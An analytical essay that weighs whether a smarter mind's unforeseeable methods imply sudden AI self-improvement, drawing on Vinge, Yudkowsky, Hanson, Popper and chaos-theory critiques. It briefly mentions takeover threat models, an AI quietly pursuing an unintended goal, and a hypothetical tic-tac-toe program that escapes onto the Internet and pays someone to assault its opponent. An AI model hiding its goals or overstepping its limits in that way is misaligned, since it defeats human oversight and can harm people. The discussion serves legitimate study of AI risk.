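# Unforeseeable capabilities of smarter minds as an argument for sudden gains

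## The argument and where it comes from

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that a mind smarter than ours would find ways to improve itself that we cannot anticipate. If they are right, a forecast based only on known methods will underestimate how fast such a mind's abilities grow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and its dangers, gave the argument its best-known form in 2008 and called the unforeseeable part "magic".

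Suppose a teacher knows only one way to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, adding them one after another, and wants to guess how long a pupil will need. At five seconds for each of the 99 additions, the teacher guesses a little over eight minutes. The pupil notices that the numbers form fifty pairs that each add up to 101, such as 1 and 100 or 2 and 99, and writes down 5,050 within seconds. Allowing for a pupil who adds twice as fast would hardly have improved the guess, because the pupil did almost no adding. A method like this, which reaches a goal with much less time or effort than the methods known before it, is a shortcut. The argument concerns a mind that looks for shortcuts in making itself more capable.

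Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it is called fast or slow depending on how long that takes. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves the abilities it uses to make further improvements. A sudden gain, or discontinuity, is a rise in ability far larger than the earlier trend would have produced over the same time. Takeoff can be fast without a sudden gain, for example if ability has always doubled every week and continues to do so. Known mechanisms are the sources of AI progress that a forecaster can already name, such as more computing power, more research labour and better training methods.

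### The story Vinge could not write

The argument began as a problem in writing fiction. Vernor Vinge, who later taught computer science at San Diego State University, was still in high school in 1962 when he wrote "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a mind enlarged by a link to a computer. *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) recounts that it was published four years later. Vinge never wrote the sequel he thought important, about the first amplified human. He once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

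A writer can say that a character is cleverer than the writer, but the writer still has to think of every clever thing the character does. Vinge thought forecasters faced the same problem. He said he had tried "a straightforward extrapolation of technology" and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He concluded that extrapolation breaks down once minds greater than ours appear.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, based a claim about history on the difficulty writers had in imagining the future. Vinge reported that writers who tried to work out in detail what technology might do had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but their own extrapolations now put it close by. Vinge called the start of this unknowable future the Singularity.

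Fiction writers can portray a character smarter than themselves by spending a month on a plan that the character makes in a minute. This works only if the character's mind is like ours but faster, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity", and not if it is better in quality. Vinge doubted that speed could make up for a difference in quality. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog.

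Vinge also expected progress to become much faster, and he gave specific reasons. People solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads. Machines that ran such experiments at much higher speeds would outpace people by a similar margin. Vinge also quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who had pointed out in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

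Vinge believed that we cannot see what greater minds will do and that they will do it quickly, but he did not derive the second belief from the first. He was even willing to predict when they would arrive from the trend in computer hardware, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. In his notes for a later lecture, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), he described what follows the Singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier advances, which makes our inability to foresee it a matter of degree. Yudkowsky joined the two beliefs by treating our inability to see what a greater mind will do as itself a reason to expect speed.

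### Five sources of discontinuity

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued, in a long series of blog posts, about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson based his doubts on history. He wrote that tools often help people to make better tools, but that no more than three bursts of such mutual improvement had ever substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

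Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. Engelbart foresaw a good deal of modern computing, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. It had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson argued that this was because most tools need a few key insights plus thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

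Yudkowsky replied with a list of five things that can break a trend. He described three on 24 November in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) and the other two the next day. In a cascade, one improvement makes a different one possible, as farming led to writing and to people who could spend their whole lives on one subject. In a cycle, the output of a process becomes its input. A nuclear chain reaction, for example, grows if each neutron produces more than one new neutron on average and dies out if each produces fewer. An insight is a piece of abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. Recursion occurs when a mind improves the machinery that does the improving, which people have barely begun to do with their own brains.

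The fifth item is "magic", a word Yudkowsky explains by example and does not use in its supernatural sense. Victorians who tried to describe the future would have talked about flying machines or gigantic engines, and a very few visionaries might have added space travel or computers like those Charles Babbage designed. They would not have thought of nanotechnology, which means building machines from individual molecules. Yudkowsky also cites turning lead into gold, which earlier people thought impossible and physicists achieved by the end of the twentieth century.

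These two examples support different conclusions. Physicists have transmuted lead, but molecular nanotechnology was still a proposal in 2008. Yudkowsky allows for this when he writes that a hundred years is enough to turn the unimaginable into "heated debates about feasibility". The Victorians' failure to foresee nanotechnology is therefore good evidence that people's lists of future technologies are incomplete, but weaker evidence that the missing technologies would work.

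Yudkowsky then extends the argument from differences in knowledge to differences in intelligence. Everyone in the eleventh, nineteenth and twentieth centuries was human, so the surprises between those centuries came from accumulated knowledge, not better brains. A gun is "magic" to a wolf in a stronger sense. The wolf can learn to fear people who carry guns, but it could never get from thinking about teeth, legs and packs to the idea of a charge of powder in a metal tube. Human genetic engineering is similarly beyond natural selection, which reshapes living things without foresight. If a century can produce such surprises among people of similar intelligence, the reasoning goes, a difference in the quality of minds should produce larger ones.

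The argument extends readily to AI, because improving one's own abilities helps with almost any other aim. A capable AI would therefore have reason to try to improve itself, and would be as inventive at that as at other tasks. Yudkowsky expects to be surprised by the result. He writes that where "higher creativity than mine is at work and looking for shorter shortcuts", the jumps he can imagine may be small compared with those the other mind can imagine.

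Yudkowsky argues that people who build a mind smarter than themselves, and see it improve faster than they thought possible, have "no right to complain", because human history should have led them to expect "a significant probability of being surprised". He puts no number on that probability. He means surprise of the Victorian sort, at something the estimate never included, rather than at a growth rate 50 percent higher than estimated.

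But the Victorians in Yudkowsky's example were wrong about what people would invent, whereas his conclusion is about how fast an AI would improve. Someone can fail to foresee nanotechnology and still guess the pace of technical progress correctly, or even overestimate it. Inferring surprising speed from surprising methods requires a further reason, and in 2008 Yudkowsky only hinted at one, when he remarked that the mind would be looking for shortcuts.

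"Magic" is also a different kind of item from the rest of the list. Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion are all processes that an observer can look for. Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor in 1942, calculated beforehand that his pile of uranium and graphite would sustain a chain reaction once it had its 57th layer, because he knew what to count. A forecaster has nothing to count in the case of "magic", because the term describes a limit on the forecaster rather than a process in the AI. It amounts to a warning that any list of causes, including Yudkowsky's own, will leave some out. It also assumes that a smarter mind already exists and is already working on itself, so it can't help explain how an AI would get that far.

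Hanson's replies beneath the post, at least those that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, address recursion but not "magic". Tyrrell, a reader of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, challenged this way of arguing. Tyrrell thought Hanson was the one who resembled Fermi, since he had a model that yielded a prediction, while Yudkowsky resembled a bystander who warns that some unforeseen event may upset the calculation. Tyrrell considered such warnings valuable but wanted to know where exactly Hanson's model went wrong. Another reader answered that Hanson had no calculation like Fermi's either, only a rough line through several historical events. That answer somewhat strengthens the argument from "magic", because a warning about omissions carries more weight against an analogy with the invention of farming than against a tested physical theory.

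### Later versions

Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013) returned to the subject in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calling it "returns on unknown unknowns". The paper supplied the reason that the earlier post had lacked: a rational agent seeks out unexpected opportunities with high returns and ignores those with low returns, so surprises should raise its returns on balance. Yudkowsky also cautioned that new discoveries can be unfavorable, as when physicists learned that nothing travels faster than light, a restriction unknown to most of the nineteenth century. He added that unknown possibilities do not justify certainty that a mind slightly smarter than a human would take over the universe in five seconds.

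He gave "magic" a modest place in his case, though readers may have seen it presented as the centrepiece of the case for a fast takeoff. He wrote that his main reasons for expecting an intelligence explosion were meant to stand without it, so he put it in the last subsection of his analysis. He also conceded that if there were no returns from unforeseeable capabilities, he did not know how anyone could find that out. He said the argument added little to his own views on policy because he already believed what it implied.

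Other writers have taken up only the claim about prediction. In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) defined unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions an intelligent system will take, even when we know its final goals. He offered a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence.

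Yampolskiy's proof nearly restates the definition, and it rules out only complete and accurate prediction. He accepts that statistical guesses may do better than chance, and that the makers of the chess computer Deep Blue knew it would try to win. His reasoning also doesn't address speed, so a mind could be consistently unpredictable to us and still take a century to improve itself.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought a version of the argument to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the book's website, in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they note that human brains closely resemble chimpanzee brains but are three or four times larger. Somewhere in that modest difference, our ancestors crossed a threshold that eventually led to the moon landings. Nobody knows what the threshold was, so nobody can tell how far a present-day AI is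 from a similar one. They write that a dozen factors could turn out to be the missing piece, and they expect progress to be "choppy and hard to predict".

In 2008 Yudkowsky stressed that we cannot think of what a smarter mind would think of. In the passage on thresholds, he and Soares instead stress that we do not understand the machines we already have, which would be a reason to expect surprises even if no AI had yet outsmarted anyone. They consider it "decently likely" that an AI will improve itself to superintelligence at unprecedented speed, but add that their main conclusion, that AI is on course to kill everyone, would hold even if takeoff were slow.

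They still keep part of the older idea when they describe what a superintelligence might build. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, also on the book's website, they call the exact technologies in their closing scenario speculative, but they regard it as "an easier call" that the technology would run close to the limits of physics. So they claim to see past Vinge's wall to roughly how capable the machines would be, but not how the machines would work.

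### The argument in four steps

With these versions side by side, the argument comes apart into four claims:

1. We cannot foresee the methods that a smarter agent will use.
2. Better methods exist, and a mind can find them by thinking.
3. On balance, the surprises speed self-improvement up.
4. The gains come suddenly.

The steps are independent, so a critic may accept some and reject others. Yampolskiy's proof, if it succeeds, establishes only that we cannot foresee the methods. Someone might agree that a greater mind would baffle us and still think that our own methods are already close to the best, or that further progress depends on slow experiments that no amount of thought can replace. Someone else might expect many undiscovered methods, but also undiscovered obstacles that take up as much time as the methods save. A steady series of small, unforeseen improvements could also speed up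 progress over the years without producing a jump.

The argument predicts a sudden gain only if all four claims hold, so moderate doubts about each one compound. A reader who gave each claim a probability of 80 percent, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the whole argument about 41 percent. The first three claims support a weaker conclusion, that forecasts from known mechanisms run too low, which the same reader would give about 51 percent. Neither number is the probability of a fast takeoff, since cycles or recursion could cause one through processes that everybody had foreseen.

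## Predicting a smarter agent's success without predicting its moves

Yampolskiy's proof that we cannot foresee a smarter agent's methods is easiest to check in chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play as well as it did by making the same moves. So anyone who plays worse, including its programmers, must fail to predict some of its moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, states the general rule that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

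A reader of the Arbital entry pointed out that a person with enough paper could work through Deep Blue's program line by line and arrive at each of its moves. The reader conceded that this would take an unfeasible amount of time, and the entry allows for the point by specifying prediction "without machine aid". The objection still matters for what the proof establishes. People fail to predict Deep Blue's moves because they cannot do that much calculation in the time a game allows, not because the moves are beyond human understanding in the way that a gun is beyond a wolf. Some of the moves are also easy to predict. When one player has just captured a piece and only one recapture makes sense, a beginner can name Deep Blue's next move, but this does not make the beginner a stronger player.

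### Knowing who will win

A spectator who cannot predict the moves of a chess game can still predict its outcome. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) imagines Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not a contender for world champion. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves. For either player, he would guess the best move he could find himself, so his guesses would be the same. Yet he believes Kasparov is the better player, and so expects the game to end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on those positions and the less on draws and wins for Mr. G. A loss by Kasparov would count against the belief, so the belief has content even though it doesn't let him predict any single move.

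In the same essay, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky cannot predict which way the car will turn at any corner, but he is sure it will end up at the airport, and he would be just as sure if the drive had started on the other side of town. Astronomers predict where a planet will be by starting from where it is now and calculating forward. Yudkowsky can predict the destination without the starting point or the intermediate steps because he knows that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the streets.

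Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* is named for the state of being unsure which actions a smarter agent will take but confident of the result it will reach. The better we think a chess program is, the less we trust our guesses about its next move and the more we trust our forecast of the game's result.

Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* saw nothing strange in being able to predict an outcome but not the actions that lead to it. One compared the driver to a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when it will turn the heating on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, but the room will stay close to 20°C. The actions vary because the device selects whichever one will produce the result. That explanation seems right, and it makes the pattern less mysterious while leaving the forecast intact. It also shows that the pattern requires little intelligence,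 since a thermostat fits it and nobody expects a thermostat to invent anything.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A thought experiment on Arbital shows that a forecast of a win need not follow from forecasts of the moves.

Suppose a forecaster who knows the rules of chess and little else is predicting Deep Blue's next move. Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and the forecaster gives each a probability of 5 percent. Exactly one of the 20 moves will occur, so these probabilities are calibrated, which means that things the forecaster rates at 5 percent happen 5 percent of the time. Probabilities can be calibrated and still be almost useless, as these are. Now suppose a second player, RandomBlue, draws each of its moves at random from the forecaster's probabilities. With 20 moves at 5 percent each, this is equivalent to rolling a twenty-sided die.

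A forecaster asked to predict the next move from a given position gives the same answer for Deep Blue as for RandomBlue, on every turn. But the forecaster gives opposite answers about whether each will win, because Deep Blue will beat nearly anyone alive and RandomBlue will lose to any child who has learned the game properly.

Suppose a game has ten critical turns, and at each of them one move holds the position while the other 19 lose. Deep Blue finds the right move every time. RandomBlue finds it one time in 20, so its chance of getting through all ten turns is about one in ten trillion. If a better forecaster puts 60 percent on the right move at every critical turn, RandomBlue still survives all ten only 0.6 percent of the time.

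The belief that Deep Blue will win cannot come from the probabilities the forecaster assigns to its moves, because RandomBlue chooses moves with the same probabilities and loses. The forecaster also knows that whichever move Deep Blue makes will probably be a good one. To turn that knowledge into better odds on particular moves, the forecaster would have to work out which moves are good, and cannot calculate far enough to do so.

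Arbital traces the gap to our lack of logical omniscience, the imaginary ability to see at once everything that follows from what one knows. In chess, the best move follows from the rules, so a logically omniscient forecaster would see it, put nearly all the probability on it and work out the winner from the predicted moves. Pinball, which readers of *Belief in Intelligence* also discussed, is a contrasting case. The ball's path is hard to calculate and its final resting place is obvious, much as Kasparov's win is easier to predict than his moves. But someone who knew the odds of every bounce could calculate from them that the ball ends up at the bottom, without assuming that it was trying to get there.

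A surprising move by Deep Blue also calls for the opposite reaction to a surprising move by RandomBlue. A chess program estimates how likely each legal move is to lead to a win, then plays the move with the highest estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives three moves winning chances of 70, 65 and 60 percent and a fourth only 20 percent, and Deep Blue plays the fourth. The forecaster may have overrated the first three moves, but it is usually more likely that they underrated the fourth, because that requires one misjudgment instead of three. The exception is when a single overlooked threat spoils several moves at once. Usually, then, the forecaster should suspect that the fourth move is good and expect the rest of the game to go worse for Deep Blue's opponent than it had seemed.

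If RandomBlue plays the same move, the die has landed on a move whose low rating was correct, and RandomBlue's opponent can expect to win sooner.

This reasoning works only if the forecaster already has good grounds for thinking the player is strong, because a surprising move looks the same whether the player is strong or weak. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from Arbital about programs that search parts of a problem that people find hard to handle. People might be unable to predict such a program's strategies even if it was less competent than they were. If an AI's research plans baffle its makers, it may have found a shortcut or it may be confused, and they can't tell which from their bafflement alone.

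### The wheel and the growth of knowledge

Long before Deep Blue, philosophers argued for a limit on foresight that does not depend on a difference in intelligence. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper tried to refute historicism, his word for theories, such as Marxism, that claim to predict the course of history from its laws or trends. McDonough (2021) summarizes the argument in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history, and historicism fails. Popper thought the decisive point was that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow".

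McDonough illustrates this with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that a growing population would outgrow finite resources and starve. Malthus made the kind of forecast Yudkowsky warns about, based on the methods of his day. He could not have known what people would later learn about producing food, managing land and controlling population, and he underestimated how much food they would grow.

Alasdair MacIntyre took up the point in *After Virtue* (1981), with an example he credited to Popper. Somebody in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. That description is itself the invention of the wheel, so nobody can invent it later. Ballor's *Tempering predictions of progress* quotes MacIntyre's conclusion that the idea of predicting a radically new concept is "conceptually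 incoherent", since the prediction would have to spell out the concept that is supposed to arrive later.

MacIntyre's reasoning holds for the content of a new idea. Popper wanted his version to prove more, and that further claim is open to objection. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, an essay from an institute that promotes Austrian economics, objects that Popper's argument succeeds only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later and do not know now, then nobody has any of it now, but it does not follow that there will be any. The essay compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they are bound to miss some exam questions, because nobody can know the answers to the questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but the class might still know every answer. The essay grants that large unforeseen discoveries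 probably lie ahead, but the grounds for expecting them are historical and cannot come from logic alone.

Partial predictions are also possible. According to Mises Wire, some people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build one. Popper accepted that economists can sometimes predict what will happen under stated conditions. Ballor, responding to a speech in which Bill Gates forecast advances in speech recognition, tablets that recognise handwriting, and touch screens, noted that MacIntyre's objection did not apply to much of the forecast because it combined concepts that people already had. Even in the Stone Age, someone could have predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads without knowing the method, just as a spectator can predict that Kasparov will win without knowing his moves.

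The proof by imitation and the argument about the wheel cover different cases. Deep Blue introduced no new concept to choose its moves. Anyone who knew the rules could have listed all 20 options, so Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments don't rule out predicting which one it would choose. Whoever invented the wheel may have been no cleverer than the people who failed to foresee it. A self-improving AI would be hard to predict for both reasons if it was smarter than its forecasters and was inventing things.

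Popper's point also applies to the AI, which cannot know its future discoveries in advance, however clever it is. In a paper on the paradox of predictability, Takács traces an argument that no agent can predict itself back to Popper's early writings. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on AI safety, defend the related assumption that no intelligent system can know for certain how its deliberation will turn out before going through it. They find this intuitively plausible but offer no proof from first principles. If they are right, an AI that planned its own improvement would have to forecast from the methods it knew, as we do, and its progress might turn out better or worse than it expected.

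### What the forecaster has to know

The visitor in the car had reasons to trust the driver, and a forecaster needs the same kind of evidence to be equally confident about an AI.

Part of that evidence concerns strength, and Deep Blue's record shows how much a forecast depends on the gap in strength between the players. In its first match against Kasparov, in 1996, Deep Blue won a game but lost the match 4–2, according to a reader of Arbital's *Deep Blue*. It won the 1997 rematch 3.5–2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a history of computer chess. An amateur could not have guessed its moves in either year. But the players were close enough in strength that nobody had good reason to be very sure of the result, which shows that a player's moves can be unpredictable without the result being predictable. Modern programs play much better than Deep Blue with far less computing power, and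 a forecaster can predict with little doubt that they will beat any human.

The agent also has to be strong in the domain the prediction is about. Deep Blue's skill at chess was no evidence that it could drive a car. A forecaster would want to see how well an AI does AI research before predicting that it will succeed at improving itself.

Knowing the agent's goal is harder than the chess example suggests. Deep Blue's programmers designed it to win chess games. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that developers cannot design goals into the systems most likely to reach general intelligence, because those systems acquire their goals in training. They imagine a robot that has learned to find a red square in a labyrinth. When it is released into the world and gets hold of red paint, it starts painting the ground, because it had learned to prefer red ground. To identify that goal beforehand, its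 makers would have needed to know how the robot would behave in new surroundings, which is what they had hoped to predict from the goal.

The objection is serious for anyone predicting what an AI would do with its abilities. It is a weaker objection to forecasts of takeoff, because greater ability helps with almost any goal and developers can assign a system the task of improving AI. Arbital makes a similar point with a giant alien machine. An engineer who found superconducting cables inside it could recognise that they carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. The forecaster still has to know that the AI is trying to improve itself, because the inference fails if a very capable system is quietly pursuing something else.

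Finally, the agent must be acting in a rich domain, one too complicated for the agents in it to know the best possible play. A superhuman mind could not play tic-tac-toe better than an ordinary person who has learned to play it perfectly.

### How soon is a different question

Even if all of this holds and a spectator is rightly certain that Deep Blue will win, the spectator still does not know whether it will need 25 moves or 80. Both wins earn the same point, and the length of the game depends partly on how stubbornly the opponent defends. Yudkowsky did expect to reach the airport in time for his flight, but he could expect this because catching the flight was part of his friend's goal and the friend presumably knew roughly how long the drive would take. Likewise, if an AI's goal is to improve as quickly as possible, we can predict that it will try to hurry, but we cannot infer from this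 how fast it could improve.

Forecasters sometimes attach a speed to a prediction about greater minds, but they have to get that speed from another source. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who doubted Vinge's view that the future beyond the Singularity is unpredictable. Bostrom was fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread through space in a spherical wave, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He could use the speed of light as a reference because nothing can travel faster, but nobody has a comparable law for how fast a mind can improve itself.

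Marxists had the same difficulty. Jordan (1963) reports in *Philosophy and Ideology* that the Soviet theorist Nikolai Bukharin maintained that Marxists could predict the direction of social change but not its timing, because they did not claim to know the "velocity of the social processes". Such a forecast is also hard to prove wrong because it gives no date.

The AI pioneers John McCarthy and Donald Michie were right that computers would beat chess masters but wrong about how long it would take. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet them that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. *Chess and Informatics* records that he won the bet in its final year, when he beat the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 to 1.5, although he lost a game to it. Two programs beat grandmasters in 1988, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

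That sort of error matters little to a chess spectator, who mainly wants to know who will win, but it leaves open the main question about takeoff, which is how fast it would happen. Two people can agree that an AI would succeed in making itself far more capable, by methods neither could have thought of, while one expects it to take a week and the other fifty years.

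## When better solutions exist to be found

A smarter agent can surprise us with a better method only if one exists, and none exists in tic-tac-toe. For step 2 of the argument to hold, much better ways of improving AI must exist, and a mind must be able to find them by thinking.

Headroom is the distance between the best method now known and the best method possible. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, measures headroom from human ability to the best possible ability in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). The paper finds that headroom differs greatly from task to task.

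Undiscovered better solutions are most likely to exist in a rich domain, where the possible strategies are too many and too irregular for us to find all the best ones. The Arbital entry *Rich domain* adds a second condition, that the rules we know must not let us easily prove that a given result is impossible. Chess meets the first condition better than the second. Nobody can search the whole game, but its rules let us prove that some results are impossible, such as checkmate by a player with only a king.

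Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* says that for a domain to be rich, it must be large and extra computing power must yield some improvement on the best current solution. A lock with a forty-digit combination has a vast number of settings, but a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one, so intelligence gives no advantage in working through them.

### Solutions we would not recognise

The teacher who added the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one had not thought of pairing them, but would see at once that the pupil's method works. Some solutions, though, would baffle us even after we had seen them. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. This person would understand a visitor's suggestion to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they do not know that an evaporating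 liquid takes up heat or that a machine can release that heat outdoors.

In this second situation, which Arbital calls strong uncontainability, an agent uses solutions we would not recognise as solutions even if we saw them beforehand. This makes headroom hard to estimate, because forecasters judge what is possible by the rules they know. In Arbital's example, if people in the 10th century had tried to put an upper limit on 20th-century technology, they would surely have set it too low in most respects.

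Still, the householder could have judged a working air conditioner by standing in front of it. Similarly, AI researchers can train a model by a method they do not understand and see how well it scores. Strong uncontainability makes such a method hard to forecast, but it need not delay its adoption.

### Ceilings and obstacles

In some domains people have already reached the limit of what is possible, and occasionally they can prove it. Suppose a program has to put 1,000 names in alphabetical order and may only compare two names at a time. Each comparison has two possible answers, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2^*k* arrangements. The names can be arranged in 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 ways, so any method needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, never needs more than 8,977, so no intelligence could improve on its worst case by more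 than 5 percent.

But the proof covers only programs that sort by comparing. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about statistics and AI, points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that programs often sort numbers without comparing them. Radix sort deals the numbers into ten piles by their last digit, gathers the piles in order, and repeats this for each digit to the left. It sorts 1,000 three-digit numbers with 3,000 placements. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't limit someone who finds a method it doesn't cover.

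A limit on how well a player can do holds only for a stated set of moves, and the world usually allows others, even in tic-tac-toe. Arbital describes a hypothetical tic-tac-toe program that turns its transistors into a radio transmitter, gets onto the Internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

In other domains better results are possible, but nobody can reach them by thought alone. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball* noted that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days but need a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. A mind that designed the vaccine in two seconds would save only two days. A smarter mind might also devise a better test, but someone would still have to vaccinate people and wait for the results.

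Step 2 requires a domain where better solutions exist and can be found by thinking. Adding up the numbers from 1 to 100 was such a domain for the teacher. Chess was another. Its rules had been public for centuries, players could try out moves in their heads, and human champions turned out to be far below the best possible play.

### The king and his pawns

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, thinks that people who worry about superintelligence assume such domains are typical. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, he argues that people haven't found shortcuts for many tasks "because they don't exist," not because people lack the intelligence to find them.

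Hoel supposes that a machine is 100 times smarter than people at everything they do. A casual player would still beat it at chess if it started with only its king and pawns. His second example is StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time. He expects that great human players would win consistently with a 30-second head start, because a machine that thinks 100 times faster cannot make its side of the game run 100 times faster. A lone machine trying to conquer the world would be even worse off, like a player with a single worker unit on a map that humanity already covers with bases.

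These examples show that material can outweigh skill, but not that better methods are rare. The chess position is all but hopeless because the rules list every legal move. The only way to regain a strong piece is to march a pawn to the far side of the board, and an opponent who still has every piece can usually capture the pawns first. Outside the game, the weaker side could refuse to start until it had a full set. Hoel would answer that games with more options are also noisier, so predictions get worse and numbers and position count for more. He is probably right about the noise, but whether it matters more than the extra options is an open question in any given domain. One reader of the essay replied that you "don't need to predict the weather" if your plan works in any weather.

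Hoel's claim, as worded, is also compatible with the argument from "magic". He denies that vastly more efficient solutions exist for *every* problem people work on, but Yudkowsky needs them only for some problems, including AI research.

In AI research, moreover, no opponent has handicapped the machine. A participant in the pinball discussion made Hoel's point with Go, where a beginner with enough extra stones on the board will beat any player. Another replied that people who are not worried about AI "are actively trying to give the AIs as many stones as they can". AI companies supply their systems with computer chips, training data and everything their own researchers have learned. Hoel's point still applies to chips, though, because a machine that needs a thousand times more of them cannot produce them by thinking alone.

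### Twelve bounces

A different denial comes from chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences grow until they dominate the outcome. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works out an example with three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and a gap *L* of 5 cm separates it from each of the others. The player tries to keep a ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

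Suppose the player's aim is off by a small distance *d*. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits it where the surface is tilted by at least *d*/*R* relative to the intended point. Bouncing doubles this angle, just as turning a mirror by one degree turns the reflected beam by two, so the actual path leaves the disk at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R* to the intended one. When the ball reaches the next disk, the paths are at least 2*dL*/*R* apart, which is 5*d*.

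So every bounce multiplies the error by at least five. If the error starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it is 5¹² times as large, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball aimed at the middle of the next disk would miss it. In the AI Impacts version of the essay, Heninger adds that quantum physics rules out doing better, because fixing the ball's position more finely than an atom's width would make its velocity less certain, and the prediction would fail after about as many bounces. Even before that limit, making the aim a million times more accurate keeps the ball predictable for fewer than nine extra bounces.

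Heninger concludes that chaos limits how well any player can do. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use the same reasoning to dispute the common assumption that there is "ample headroom" above humans in nearly every domain.

The calculation is correct, but the conclusion about skill does not follow from it, as Gwern argued in the LessWrong discussion. Professional pinball players can keep a ball in play for days. According to Heninger's own essay, they catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that returns it to the flippers, and avoid the parts of the board where its path is chaotic. They don't need to predict the hundredth bounce because they regain control of the ball before then.

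Controlling a system can be much easier than predicting it. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would disperse within milliseconds if left alone, yet fast and fairly simple control systems hold it in place. Gwern adds that quick reactions, good predictions and strong interventions can substitute for one another. A pinball player who wanted a high score badly enough could also guide the ball with a magnet or open the machine and change its settings.

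*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects instead that chaos limits human planning too, yet people have still achieved a great deal. The argument from chaos therefore also has to assume that humanity has already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world. Nobody has shown that, and anyone who tried would have to explain why human science is still progressing.

These replies refute the claim that unpredictability caps skill. They give less support to step 2, because control requires equipment, such as the pinball player's flippers or the reactor's magnets and sensors. AI Impacts draws a more careful conclusion when it discusses the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who argued that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, judges and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors,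 members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts suggests that each additional unit of intelligence brings a smaller benefit in a chaotic setting, but doubts that the benefit falls close to zero.

AI research looks more like the professional's pinball than the physicist's. Researchers want the finished network to score well, and if it doesn't, they can adjust something and try again. They don't have to predict how each of the billions of numbers inside the network will change during training.

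### Problems that get hard quickly

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. A famous example is the traveling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. With 85,900 cities, the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. For every known method that guarantees the shortest route, the work grows explosively with the number of cities in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this.

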